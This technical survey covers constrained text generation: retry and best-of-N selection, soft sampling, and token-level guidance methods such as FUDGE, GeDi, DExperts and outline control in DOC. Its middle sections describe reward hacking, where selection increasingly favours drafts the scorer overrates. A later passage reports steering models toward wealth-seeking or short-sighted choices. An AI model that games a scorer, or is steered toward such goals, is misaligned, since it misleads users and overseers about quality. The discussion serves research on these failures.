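In practice, retries help much less than that calculation implies. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a prompt as passed if any attempt met every constraint. The joint pass rate rose by at most 22 points for GPT-5.2, 22 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick. Independent attempts would have added 53, 54 and 51 points, about the most that five such attempts can add at any starting rate. On average, at least 4.98 of the five drafts were distinct, so the models were writing different texts that failed in the same way.

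Vasileva found that constraint failures are nearly independent, but this holds only within a single response. Across several responses to one prompt, a failure on the first attempt is strong evidence that the second will fail too, because both come from the same base distribution and have the same pass probability. If that probability is near zero, all five attempts will probably fail.

A mixture of easy and impossible prompts can reproduce the shortfall. Suppose a model can never satisfy 44% of the prompts and satisfies each of the others 59% of the time. A single attempt passes 33% of the time, and at least one of five attempts passes 55% of the time, a gain of 22 points. If every prompt had the same 33% chance of passing on each attempt, at least one of five would pass 87% of the time.

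Differences in pass rate between prompts reduce success more when the average pass rate is low. If the average stays at 5.7%, but drafts pass half the time on a tenth of the prompts and 0.8% of the time on the rest, five drafts succeed on 13% of prompts instead of 25%, and 52 drafts succeed on 40% instead of 95%. Any spread in the pass rate p lowers the result because the chance of success rises more slowly as p increases, so the easy prompts gain less in total than the hard ones lose.

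A practitioner can use this to decide when to stop. Fifty failures in a row on one prompt make it unlikely that p is above 6%, so another fifty drafts are not worth generating. Unlike drawing more drafts, rewording the prompt, dropping a constraint or switching models changes the base distribution. Vasileva did not test retries with such changes, so how much they would help is unknown.

### Scores instead of pass or fail

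Unlike rejection, which returns nothing until a draft passes, reranking always returns a draft. If the score is the number of constraints met, best-of-N can improve the output even when no draft meets them all. With ten independent constraints that each hold 80% of the time, a single draft meets eight on average and all ten 11% of the time. The best of five drafts meets 9.3 on average and all ten 43% of the time.

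For properties that come in degrees, always taking the top score gives the user only one control, the number of drafts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second. It draws N drafts and picks one at random, choosing draft i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

where r is the score and λ a temperature. As λ approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ picks a draft at random. With enough drafts, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base probability of each text by e^(r/λ) and rescales. The tilted distribution is the counterpart of the target distribution for graded scores: it reaches its average score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base.

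The paper proves that the distance to the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of drafts. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N nats. Like rejection, reranking needs many more drafts to enforce a strong preference. At λ = 0.5, tilting multiplies the odds of a text that scores 1 over one that scores 0 by 7, and 14 drafts bring the output within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 22,000, and the same guarantee takes about 55,000 drafts.

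### The cost of length

Suppose a text has 20 sentences and each independently meets its constraint half the time. A whole draft passes about once in a million (2^20) tries, so getting one that passes takes about 21 million sentences on average. Abandoning each draft at its first bad sentence and starting over lowers the total to about 2 million. If the program instead keeps the good sentences and redraws only the one that failed, each sentence takes two tries on average and the whole text takes 40.

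The sentence-by-sentence method samples exactly from the target distribution only if each sentence's chance of passing does not depend on the sentences before it. Otherwise, it returns too many texts whose openings are hard to continue. Rejecting whole drafts would discard most of those openings when their continuations failed. The method also needs a constraint that a program can check one sentence at a time, so it can't enforce one like "the story ends happily."

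*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* generalizes this comparison. It treats a text as m independent symbols and the text's score as the average of the symbols' scores, each between 0 and 1. The chance that a text's score beats the mean by at least ε is at most e^(−2mε²), which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. If each of 100 symbols is good half the time, getting a text with at least 70 good symbols takes at least 2,980 drafts on average. Drawing two candidates for each symbol and keeping the better one gives 75 good symbols on average, and the number of candidates per symbol does not need to grow with the length of the text.

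The theorem for soft best-of-N has the same form. Let V be the variance of the weight e^(r/λ) for one symbol, divided by the square of its mean. When N whole drafts of m symbols compete, the distance to the tilted distribution is at most

$$\log\left(1+\frac{(1+V)^m-1}{N}\right)$$

The expression here is (1+V)^m − 1 because the squared means and second moments of independent symbols multiply. The published statement has the smaller V^m instead. With either expression, the number of drafts can grow exponentially with length.

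For example, if the tilt raises each symbol's chance of being good from 50% to 75%, then V is 0.25. For this case, the table shows how many candidates guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 nats for the whole text.

| Symbols in the text | Whole drafts needed | Candidates needed per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 815 | 50 |
| 100 | 47 billion | 250 |

The paper acknowledges that real tokens depend on one another and that few scores are simple averages. It also notes that selecting at every symbol requires running the scorer each time, which may take more computation than generating the extra drafts. A compromise is to write a chunk of text several times, keep the best version and move on to the next chunk. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

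### When more drafts make the result worse

Everything so far assumes that the checker or scorer is right. An imperfect pass/fail checker limits reliability, however many drafts the program generates. Suppose that 2% of drafts meet the constraint, and the checker passes all of them along with 2% of the bad drafts. About half of the drafts that pass are then bad. If half of all drafts met the constraint, about 98% of those passed by the same checker would be good, so a checker needs to be much stricter when drafts rarely meet the constraint.

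An accurate checking program can also enforce a rule more literally than its author intended, so rejection keeps responses that satisfy the rule but not its purpose. In the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, 82% of the responses that passed one code-block requirement contained an empty block.

A graded scorer has a more serious problem, because the result can get worse as N increases. Each score reflects both the draft's quality and the scorer's error. The highest-scoring of a few drafts probably deserves its score, but as the number of drafts grows into the thousands, the winner is increasingly likely to be one that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

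Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put numbers on the trade-off. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on ordinary drafts. Best-of-N can make any particular text at most N times likelier than it was, so the mean squared error on selected drafts is at most Nε², and the average error at most ε√N. Meanwhile, the chance that no good draft is in the batch falls as N grows. For a pass/fail constraint with pass probability Z, the expected shortfall in quality is, up to constant factors, at most

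$$e^{-NZ}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

With Z = 0.02 and ε = 0.02, this comes to 0.51 at 50 drafts, 0.30 at 200 and 0.63 at 1,000. The constants make the exact values unreliable, but the overall pattern suggests that quality can improve until the batch is likely to contain a good draft. After that, more drafts mostly give the scorer more chances to be wrong.

How much error a method can tolerate depends on coverage, which measures how much more likely the model would have to make good outputs to produce them reliably. For the target distribution, the coverage coefficient is 1/Z. Huang and colleagues prove that no method restricted to sampling and scoring drafts can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about a quarter of ε√(1/Z). If drafts satisfy a constraint a hundred times less often, the scorer therefore has to be ten times as accurate for the same guarantee.

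Experiments on problems with known answers show directly that accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of drafts grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, and used a small reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, to select among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. On BigBench-Hard, a harder mix of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

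These tests use small models and measure whether answers are correct, not whether they follow constraints. But the argument does not depend on the subject matter, so it should also apply to classifiers for tone or style, which are the same kind of scorer, though not to word counters.

### Remedies for a weak scorer

The simplest precaution is soft best-of-N, which does not always choose the top-scoring draft. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between its output distribution and the base distribution is at most R/λ nats, where R is the highest possible score, however many drafts it draws. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter model with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N deteriorated at large N, and soft selection reduced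 the damage. According to the same analysis, choosing the top-scoring draft is better when the scorer is accurate.

λ is hard to choose because the right value depends on errors the user can't see. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots. Moderate settings improved outcomes, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper describes the remedy as modest.

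Huang and colleagues argue that exponential weights are too aggressive. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each draft a weight that rises linearly with its score above a threshold and is zero below it. The program estimates the threshold from the N drafts so that the weights average 1, then accepts each draft with a probability proportional to its weight. This is rejection sampling for graded scores, and linear weights reduce the number of drafts it needs. If the score range is ten times the parameter that sets the strength of selection, the linear version needs on the order of 10 drafts, while the exponential version can need 22,000. For a fixed selection strength, the guaranteed quality does not fall as N grows.

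They compared it with best-of-N at 8,192 drafts, using the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single draft.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

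Huang and colleagues' method kept the worst reward model from making results worse, but replacing that model gained far more. With the two best reward models, their method and best-of-N performed about equally. They also tuned the strength of selection for each case, which favors their method, and many of the differences on other tests were within the margin of error. They suggest that the methods nearly tied because, when answers are simply right or wrong, theory predicts that best-of-N is already close to optimal with a well-chosen N. Many hard constraints are likewise either met or not met.

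Yu and colleagues correct the reward model's scores. They train a small network to predict that model's internal features on ordinary responses. A large prediction error means the response is unlike those the reward model scores reliably, so they subtract a penalty proportional to the error. They trained the network only on GSM8K responses. The table lists accuracy at the best N, then at 512 drafts.

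| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty works, but the last column shows that on the two harder tests, choosing the most typical response did better than combining typicality with the reward model. The reward model apparently contributed little there besides errors. A preference for typical responses may also be a poor fit for constraints that few drafts meet. If only one draft in fifty meets the constraint, the drafts worth keeping are unusual by definition, and the penalty may remove them.

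*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) introduces the newest of these selection rules, which adapts to each prompt based on how the highest scores in a batch are distributed. The rule moves towards the cautious linear weights when many drafts score near the maximum, and towards exponential weights when high scores are rare, because a standout is then more likely to be worth choosing. In tests with up to 1,024 drafts, best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost accuracy, and the linear weights stopped improving early. The adaptive rule avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the linear weights. However, it needs a large batch to estimate the distribution of high scores. With about 50 drafts, the estimate uses the top seven scores, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it is noisy with fewer drafts.

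A bad choice of settings for any of these methods doesn't show up in the scorer's output, because the selected score keeps rising while quality falls. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic of the highest scores as an audit before deployment, but this also requires independent verification of the true quality. People or a separate, more reliable checker can provide it by judging a sample of the selected drafts at several values of N. If they rate the drafts selected from 64 lower than those selected from 16, the extra 48 drafts cost money and make the output worse.

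## Guiding each token with a predictor of the finished text

Rejection sampling discards a whole draft for a fault that may have been predictable after ten words. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a predictor of the finished text to steer away from such faults at every token. DOC's outline controller builds on FUDGE, and many other token-level guidance methods differ from it mainly in where the prediction comes from.

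### Bayes' rule at each step

Write a for the event that the finished text meets the constraint. Sampling from the target distribution one token at a time requires the probability of each next token given a. Bayes' rule splits this into two parts:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{P(a \mid x_{\le t})}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The first factor is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The numerator of the fraction is the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint if this token comes next and the base model writes the rest. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can ignore it and rescale the products to sum to 1.

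When the step probabilities are multiplied together, each denominator cancels the numerator of the step before. This leaves P(x)c(x)/Z, the target distribution. A perfect predictor therefore gives the same distribution as rejection sampling, but needs only one draft.

In the five-digit task, a perfect predictor outputs 1/16 after a leading 0, because the four remaining coin flips must all come up 0, and it outputs 1 after a leading 1. Multiplying each prediction by the base probability of 1/2 gives 1/32 and 16/32, so the sampler starts with 0 with probability 1/17. After a leading 0, the predictor outputs 0 for any 1, so the sampler has to write 00000. After a leading 1, every prediction is 1 and the flips stay fair. Each of the 17 valid strings therefore has probability 1/17, as the target requires.

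Outside toy cases, Kim and colleagues' hardness result rules out a predictor that is both efficient and perfect for every model and constraint, so FUDGE trains a classifier to approximate one.

### Training and running the predictor

The training data are complete texts, each labeled by whether it has the attribute. Yang and Klein train the classifier on every prefix of each text, giving each prefix the label of the complete text. If 1,000 training texts begin with the same words and 300 of them are formal, the classifier's error on that opening is lowest when it outputs 0.3. That is the probability the formula needs, provided the training texts come from the base model.

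At each step, the program takes the 200 tokens that the base model rates most likely, appends each to the text so far, and runs the predictor on all 200 results. It adds the log of each prediction to the token's own log-probability, rescales, and draws a token. Running the predictor this often is practical only if it is small, and Yang and Klein used light recurrent networks. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) compares this approach with a predictor that scores all next tokens at once, which would not need the cut to the top candidates but would have less capacity to judge each one.

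Suppose an email has to be formal, and the model is choosing its first word.

| First word | Base probability | Predictor | Product | Rescaled | Rescaled with predictor squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Hello | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Dear | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The products sum to 0.30, which is the probability, before the first word is chosen, that the email will be formal. "Hey" still has a probability of 0.20 because a tenth of the emails that begin with it are formal, and the target distribution includes those emails.

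The last column raises the predictor to the power of 2, which is the same as doubling its log before adding it. This strengthens the guidance, but the denominators no longer cancel, so the sampler no longer samples from the target distribution. In the five-digit task, squaring a perfect predictor cuts the frequency of 00000 from 1 in 17 to 1 in 257. The pass rate was already 100%, so squaring only adds distortion. An exponent can still help when the predictor is flawed. If its outputs are too close together, such as 0.4 and 0.6 where the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, a power above 1 moves their ratio closer to the true one.

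### The 2021 experiments

Yang and Klein's experiments used small models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the hardest test, GPT-2 Medium was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker required the second line to have ten syllables in iambic metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Yang and Klein used separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, trained on ten million GPT-2 texts that contained practically no correct couplets.

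FUDGE passed 44% of the time and a fine-tuned copy of the model 21%. The unguided model and PPLM, an earlier method that steers with gradients, never passed. In one of FUDGE's successes, the line had to rhyme with "fear". Writing "clear" after seven syllables would have made the line too short, but the model wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable. FUDGE's output was less fluent than the unguided model's. Its average perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, was 71, compared with 44. Yang and Klein acknowledge that a system with hard word-by-word rules for metre and rhyme could pass every time.

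In the topic experiment, each of seven topics, such as space or politics, had a list of words, and the predictor estimated how likely each word was to appear later in the text. FUDGE added the log-probabilities of all N words on the list with a weight of 4/N, as if four words picked at random had to appear, because requiring every word would be too strict. Yang and Klein counted related words that were not on the list. The average count over 420 short texts was 0.59 for FUDGE, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.22 for the unguided model. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated the two about equally fluent.

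The number of words required also set the strength of the control. Going from two words to four to eight raised the count of related words from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76. Perplexity rose only slightly with the first doubling, from 39 to 41, but the second raised it to 57, a considerable loss of fluency.

The last experiment translated informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. With a translation model that had not been trained on such conversations, FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51. It also raised BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.0 to 18.0. Translating first and then rewriting with a separate style model reached a formality score of 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.9 because the rewritten sentences lost the original meaning.

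### Where the estimate goes wrong

FUDGE makes a prediction at every token, so small errors can accumulate. If the sampler makes each token of a particular 100-token text 5% likelier than it should be, it will produce that text about 130 times too often. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and later text can make up for some mistakes. After one rude sentence, for example, a tone predictor can still steer the next one towards politeness. But a forbidden word or a missed rhyme stays in the text. If each of 100 tokens carries a 1% risk of such a mistake, only 37% of texts will avoid one.

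Guidance also has no effect when the predictor gives every candidate token the same score. If a story has a 2% chance of a happy ending whichever word comes first, multiplying each candidate's probability by 0.02 and rescaling leaves the distribution unchanged. Over a whole successful text, a perfect predictor's output must rise from Z to 1. For a constraint that one draft in fifty meets, that is a fifty-fold rise, or the same 3.9 nats that separate the base distribution from the target. If the predictor scores all candidates equally until the last paragraph, the whole rise has to happen there, and by then the plot may not allow a happy ending.

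Models' internal activations appear to contain some information about text that comes later. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the activations of four models could be used to predict the types of upcoming story events. For the next event, these predictions scored 0.19 to 0.28 higher, on a precision scale from 0 to 1, than a baseline that used only how common each type was. The advantage generally shrank for events further ahead, but only 5 to 12 stories were left to test for the furthest events, so the distance at which it disappears is unknown.

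Early words can also be more informative than they look. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of each outcome by stopping a model after every sentence and letting it finish ten times. On one borderline request, the model complied 70% of the time when its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". A predictor trained on this model's own continuations might learn this difference, which no human reader would guess from the words.

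An ordinary classifier is a poor substitute for such a predictor because recognising a property in a finished text is a different task from forecasting it. Kortukov and colleagues trained one simple classifier on activations from every sentence and another only on activations from final answers. The second predicted outcomes much worse early in the reasoning and caught up only near the answer. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which used FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for the same reason. *Merge and Guide* (2025) makes a similar point about reward models, which are trained on complete responses and so give low and inaccurate scores to unfinished ones.

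Rare constraints are harder to predict. Only about 23 of 10,000 ordinary Gemma-2B texts contain the word "amazing", which leaves few positive examples to learn from, and a predictor that always outputs zero would be right 99.8% of the time. Small absolute errors also matter, because guidance depends on the ratios between predictions. If two candidate tokens have true chances of 0.01 and 0.04 of leading to a text with the word, their predictions should differ by a factor of four, but a predictor that is off by 0.1 on average cannot separate them.

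A predictor that does well on its training data may do worse in use, because it learns from the base model's usual output and guidance steers the model away from that output. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) identifies this gap as a main cause of poor estimates. Its remedy is to generate texts with guidance, retrain the predictor on them, and repeat. The translation experiment had a cruder mismatch, since its formality predictor was trained on people's written comments about entertainment and music.

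Finally, considering only the top 200 candidates can exclude a token that the constraint requires. Suppose a required word has a base probability of 0.001 and ranks below the top 200. If choosing it gives a 90% chance of success and choosing anything else gives 0.1%, the target distribution gives it a probability of about 47%, but the pruned sampler never chooses it. The cut hardly mattered in the topic experiment, where the count of related words was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. But there are many ways to write about space, so this result may not hold when the constraint requires a particular word.

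### Adding predictors together

FUDGE lets a user combine constraints by adding the log-probabilities from several predictors, as Yang and Klein did for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. This multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far.

Suppose a one-line forecast must mention both rain and sun, and the model has written "Tomorrow will be". The model is equally likely to continue with "all" or "part". After "all", it writes "rain" or "sun", each half the time, and then stops. After "part", it completes the phrase "part sun, part rain" 40% of the time and otherwise mentions neither.

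| Next word | Chance of rain | Chance of sun | Product | True chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| part | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Although both predictors are perfect, the combined sampler picks "all" 61% of the time, and every text that continues from "all" fails. The conflict shows up only at the next token, after "all" has already been chosen. Whichever word the model writes there, the prediction for either "rain" or "sun" drops to zero.

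Overlapping attributes cause the opposite problem. If one predictor estimates whether an email will be formal, another estimates whether it will be businesslike, and the two nearly always agree, adding both counts the same evidence twice. The result is close to the squared column in the email example, with "Hey" at 0.04 instead of 0.20.

A single predictor trained on texts labelled for both attributes would avoid both errors but would be less flexible. Ten attributes can form 1,023 combinations, and the larger combinations have very few positive examples. In practice, developers keep separate predictors and tune their weights. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) does this for headlines, with a weighted penalty on any token that makes the headline look more like clickbait. Tuning the weights can balance two goals, but it can't make the sampler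 reliably avoid "all", because both predictions for that token really are higher.

### Gradients, paired models and lookahead

Before FUDGE, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method of the same kind that changes the model's internal state instead of its output probabilities. A transformer stores intermediate results for all the tokens it has read so far. Before each new token, PPLM runs a small classifier on the model's internal activations and computes which change to the stored results would most increase the predicted probability of the desired attribute. It then adjusts the stored results in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and recomputes the next-token probabilities.

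Without a constraint, this soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore also penalises KL divergence from the unmodified model and mixes the new next-token probabilities with the old ones. A step size sets the strength of control, and setting it to zero restores the original model. The classifier can be tiny, with about a thousand parameters, or just a list of words. But the method is slow, needs access to the model's internals, and looks only one token ahead, whereas FUDGE's predictor estimates whether the finished text will have the attribute. PPLM's failure on couplets may have a different cause. Yang and Klein found that its metre and rhyme predictors were very poor, and suspect that the model's last layer does not expose this information.

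Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a cheaper way to score every token in the vocabulary. They trained a small language model to write in either of two modes, one with the desired attribute and one without, and compared the probabilities that the two modes give to the same text. By Bayes' rule, if the modes are equally common,

$$P(\text{desired} \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P_{+}(x_{\le t})}{P_{+}(x_{\le t}) + P_{-}(x_{\le t})}$$

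A language model gives probabilities for all next tokens in one pass, so GeDi can score the whole vocabulary in two passes, one for each mode. Comparing the modes also cancels out tendencies they share. A model trained on film reviews tends to write "cinematic" whether the review is good or bad, so the comparison doesn't favor the word, and GeDi can steer other kinds of text without turning them into film reviews. With GPT2-XL, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance and 3.1 for PPLM.

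GeDi does not sample from the target distribution. Krause and colleagues raise the classification probability to a power above 1, divide log-probabilities by the length of the text so far, and remove tokens with low scores. They present these steps as heuristics that worked well.

DExperts simplifies the comparison further. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on desirable text (the expert) and another on undesirable text (the anti-expert), and added the difference between their logits to the base model's:

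$$z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})$$

If the expert gives a token a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 4%, then with α = 2 the token's base probability falls to a quarter of its value before rescaling. To protect fluency, DExperts first discards all but the base model's most likely tokens. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. DExperts also worked on a version of GPT-3 whose interface returned only the top 100 tokens. Shortening the list of candidate tokens does less harm when the aim is to avoid something, because the sampler needs only one acceptable token on the list.

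Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, the perplexity of those continuations, and how often guidance towards a positive tone succeeded.

| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52% | 25 | 50% | 0% |
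| PPLM | 52% | 33 | 53% | 9% |
| GeDi | 22% | 60 | 86% | 27% |
| DExperts | 13% | 32 | 94% | 36% |

The last column is the most useful for judging control strength. The negative prompts were openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively. Guidance that worked 94% of the time on neutral openings worked barely a third of the time on these, so a high score on easy prompts is weak evidence that a method can enforce a constraint the model rarely meets unguided. The idea is still used with newer models. Wang and colleagues list DExperts under contrastive decoding, a family that now includes ROSE, which contrasts one model's outputs under two opposite prompts and so needs no trained experts.

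A program can also look ahead by having the model continue the text. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) does this for keyword constraints, without a trained predictor. The program keeps several partial texts at once and generates a short continuation for each candidate token. The more probable a missing keyword becomes anywhere in that continuation, the larger the bonus added to the token's score. For example, if the sentence must still include "snow", "winter" can outscore "summer" even though the model rates "summer" as more probable.

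When an ordinary GPT-2 had to write a sentence using a given set of words, the lookahead raised the share of words included only from 96.7% to 97.1%. Human ratings of overall quality improved more, from 2.50 to 2.70 out of 3. An earlier version without lookahead could already force the words in, and adding lookahead mostly helped place them sensibly. This method searches for a high-scoring text instead of sampling from the target distribution, and it can't account for text beyond its short continuations.

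### Guidance as a value function

In reinforcement learning, the value of an unfinished state is the expected final reward from that state. If the reward is 1 when the text passes and 0 when it fails, the value of a prefix is the probability that FUDGE estimates. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that FUDGE's training procedure learns this value when applied to texts from the base model. Their variant, CD-Q, trains each prediction to match the average of its predictions one token later, and uses the real reward only at the end of the text.

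Their sampler then multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the value and λ the strength. This works with any numerical reward, but for a pass/fail constraint it differs from Bayes' rule. A token that makes failure certain has a value of 0 and a multiplier of 1, so it keeps some probability. In the five-digit task, a λ of about 2.96 gives the right odds for the first digit, but after a leading 0 the sampler writes the second 0 only 59% of the time. The rule requires it every time, so no single λ gives the target distribution.

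Controlling every token can work less well than choosing among finished drafts. Mudgal and colleagues scored dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness, and choosing each token by its predicted score barely improved the results. Using the same predictor to choose among blocks of up to 32 tokens helped substantially, though still less than best-of-N on finished drafts. When the goal was longer replies, choosing the best of 6 candidates for each block matched choosing the best of 50 complete drafts.

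Noise in the predictor is a likely reason. In picking which of two complete responses people preferred, the reward model was right 71% of the time and both value predictors about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. An estimate only slightly better than chance can still separate two blocks that differ a lot, but two candidate tokens usually differ much less.

The predictor can at least be reused, since a CD-Q predictor trained with one PaLM 2 model worked on larger ones without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues also combined rewards during generation. Optimising for helpfulness made replies longer, and adding a length penalty brought them back to normal but made them somewhat less helpful.

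### Newer predictors

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the Bayes formula but changes how programs estimate its second factor. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the learned guess with an exact calculation on a simpler model, a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states and produces one token from each state it visits. Its future tokens depend only on its current state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text and sum over every possible continuation without listing them.

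The attribute classifier has to be simple for this to work. TRACE gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying its tokens' weights. If the average weight is 0.99 for tokens from one state and 0.9 for tokens from another, 20 more tokens score 0.82 on average from the first state and 0.12 from the second. TRACE can therefore detect when a harmless-looking word is likely to lead to toxic text. Adding an attribute requires fitting only these weights, which took about three seconds for each of 76 fictional characters. Guidance adds about 10% to the time per token.

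A product of word weights can't represent word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score. Weng and colleagues also combine attributes as FUDGE does, by multiplying the separate predictions for each one. This seems avoidable, because multiplying two sets of word weights gives another set of word weights, from which the program could compute the joint score exactly, at least for the simplified model.

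A hidden Markov model's predictions also depend little on the preceding text. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "they fired the ___ after just one". Filling the gap with "coach" rather than "employee" should make "season" and "game" more likely, but it hardly changed the Markov model's predictions. The paper's method, LTLA, uses the large language model's activations to set the Markov model's starting state, and the Markov model then computes the sum over continuations. In a detoxification test, LTLA cut average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015 and added 14% to the running time. It improved predictions most for the next few tokens, so it probably helps less with long-range constraints.

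Reading the language model's activations also saves computation, because the model has already processed the text. *ECO Decoding* (2025) describes dialogue systems that add a second output layer to the language model. This layer predicts the attribute for every possible next token at once, so the systems don't need a separate classifier.

Kortukov and colleagues also read activations, but they let the model write several candidate sentences, then keep the one with the best predicted outcome. Their predictor predicted which of two behaviours was more likely with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. Fluency hardly suffers because the model writes every sentence in the ordinary way. Perplexity rose in only one of 12 tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with nine for a method that changes the activations directly.

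Like reranking whole responses, choosing among candidate sentences works only if at least one candidate leads toward the desired text. On questions about short-sighted rewards, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B chose the short-sighted option 46% of the time without guidance, and guidance could lower that rate to 5% or raise it to 89%. On questions about seeking wealth, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option only 8% of the time without guidance. The same method raised that rate to 25%, but 18% of the responses no longer followed the required format.

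## Keeping a long story to a detailed outline

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on texts no longer than a short paragraph. A year later, they and two colleagues used it in DOC to keep stories of about 3,500 words to an outline. Besides remarking on limited control strength, the DOC paper reports a small experiment in which the researchers turned off token-level guidance but kept the prompt and reranking.

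An outline is hard to enforce because a passage has to show a particular event, in a particular place, with particular characters, and no program can check any of these exactly.

### Re3 and its missing plot points

DOC builds on *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022), an earlier system by the same four researchers that relied on prompting and reranking. Re3 started from a premise of a few sentences and had GPT-3 add a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. The model then wrote four 256-token passages for each point. Its context window held only 1,024 tokens, about a third of the finished story, so Re3 built a new prompt before each passage, containing relevant character descriptions, the earlier outline points, a summary of recent events, the current outline point and the previous passage word for word.

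Two rerankers chose among alternative continuations. One estimated whether a passage followed coherently from the text before it, and the other whether it matched the current outline point. When annotators compared Re3 with a version without reranking, they judged 63% of Re3's stories relevant to the premise and 43% of the other version's. Removing the plan instead lowered relevance from 64% to 51%.

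Even so, Re3 sometimes left out parts of its outline. In one example, the outline began with a student named Shannon arriving in the 19th century and meeting a man named Jaxon. The story instead opened with Shannon running late to meet her friend Hannah, and introduced Jaxon as the man who had proposed to Hannah. Later passages returned to the outline.

### How limited is "limited"?

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *DOC*, took Re3's omission of parts of a three-point outline as evidence that prompting and reranking can shift the model's distribution only so far. They expected Re3 to do worse with a detailed outline. They also argued that the strength of a prompt is hard to adjust.

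The methods themselves explain part of this. DOC reranks eight candidates at a time, which can make any given passage at most eight times likelier and shift the distribution by at most 1.2 nats. If one candidate in a hundred shows the required event, a batch of eight contains one only 8% of the time. But this limit applies to each passage separately, and DOC may write up to eight passages for an outline item. That allows 64 candidates, and at the same odds at least one of them shows the event 47% of the time. The reranker may still fail to identify it, since DOC reuses Re3's relevance reranker, which was trained on only 2,000 examples.

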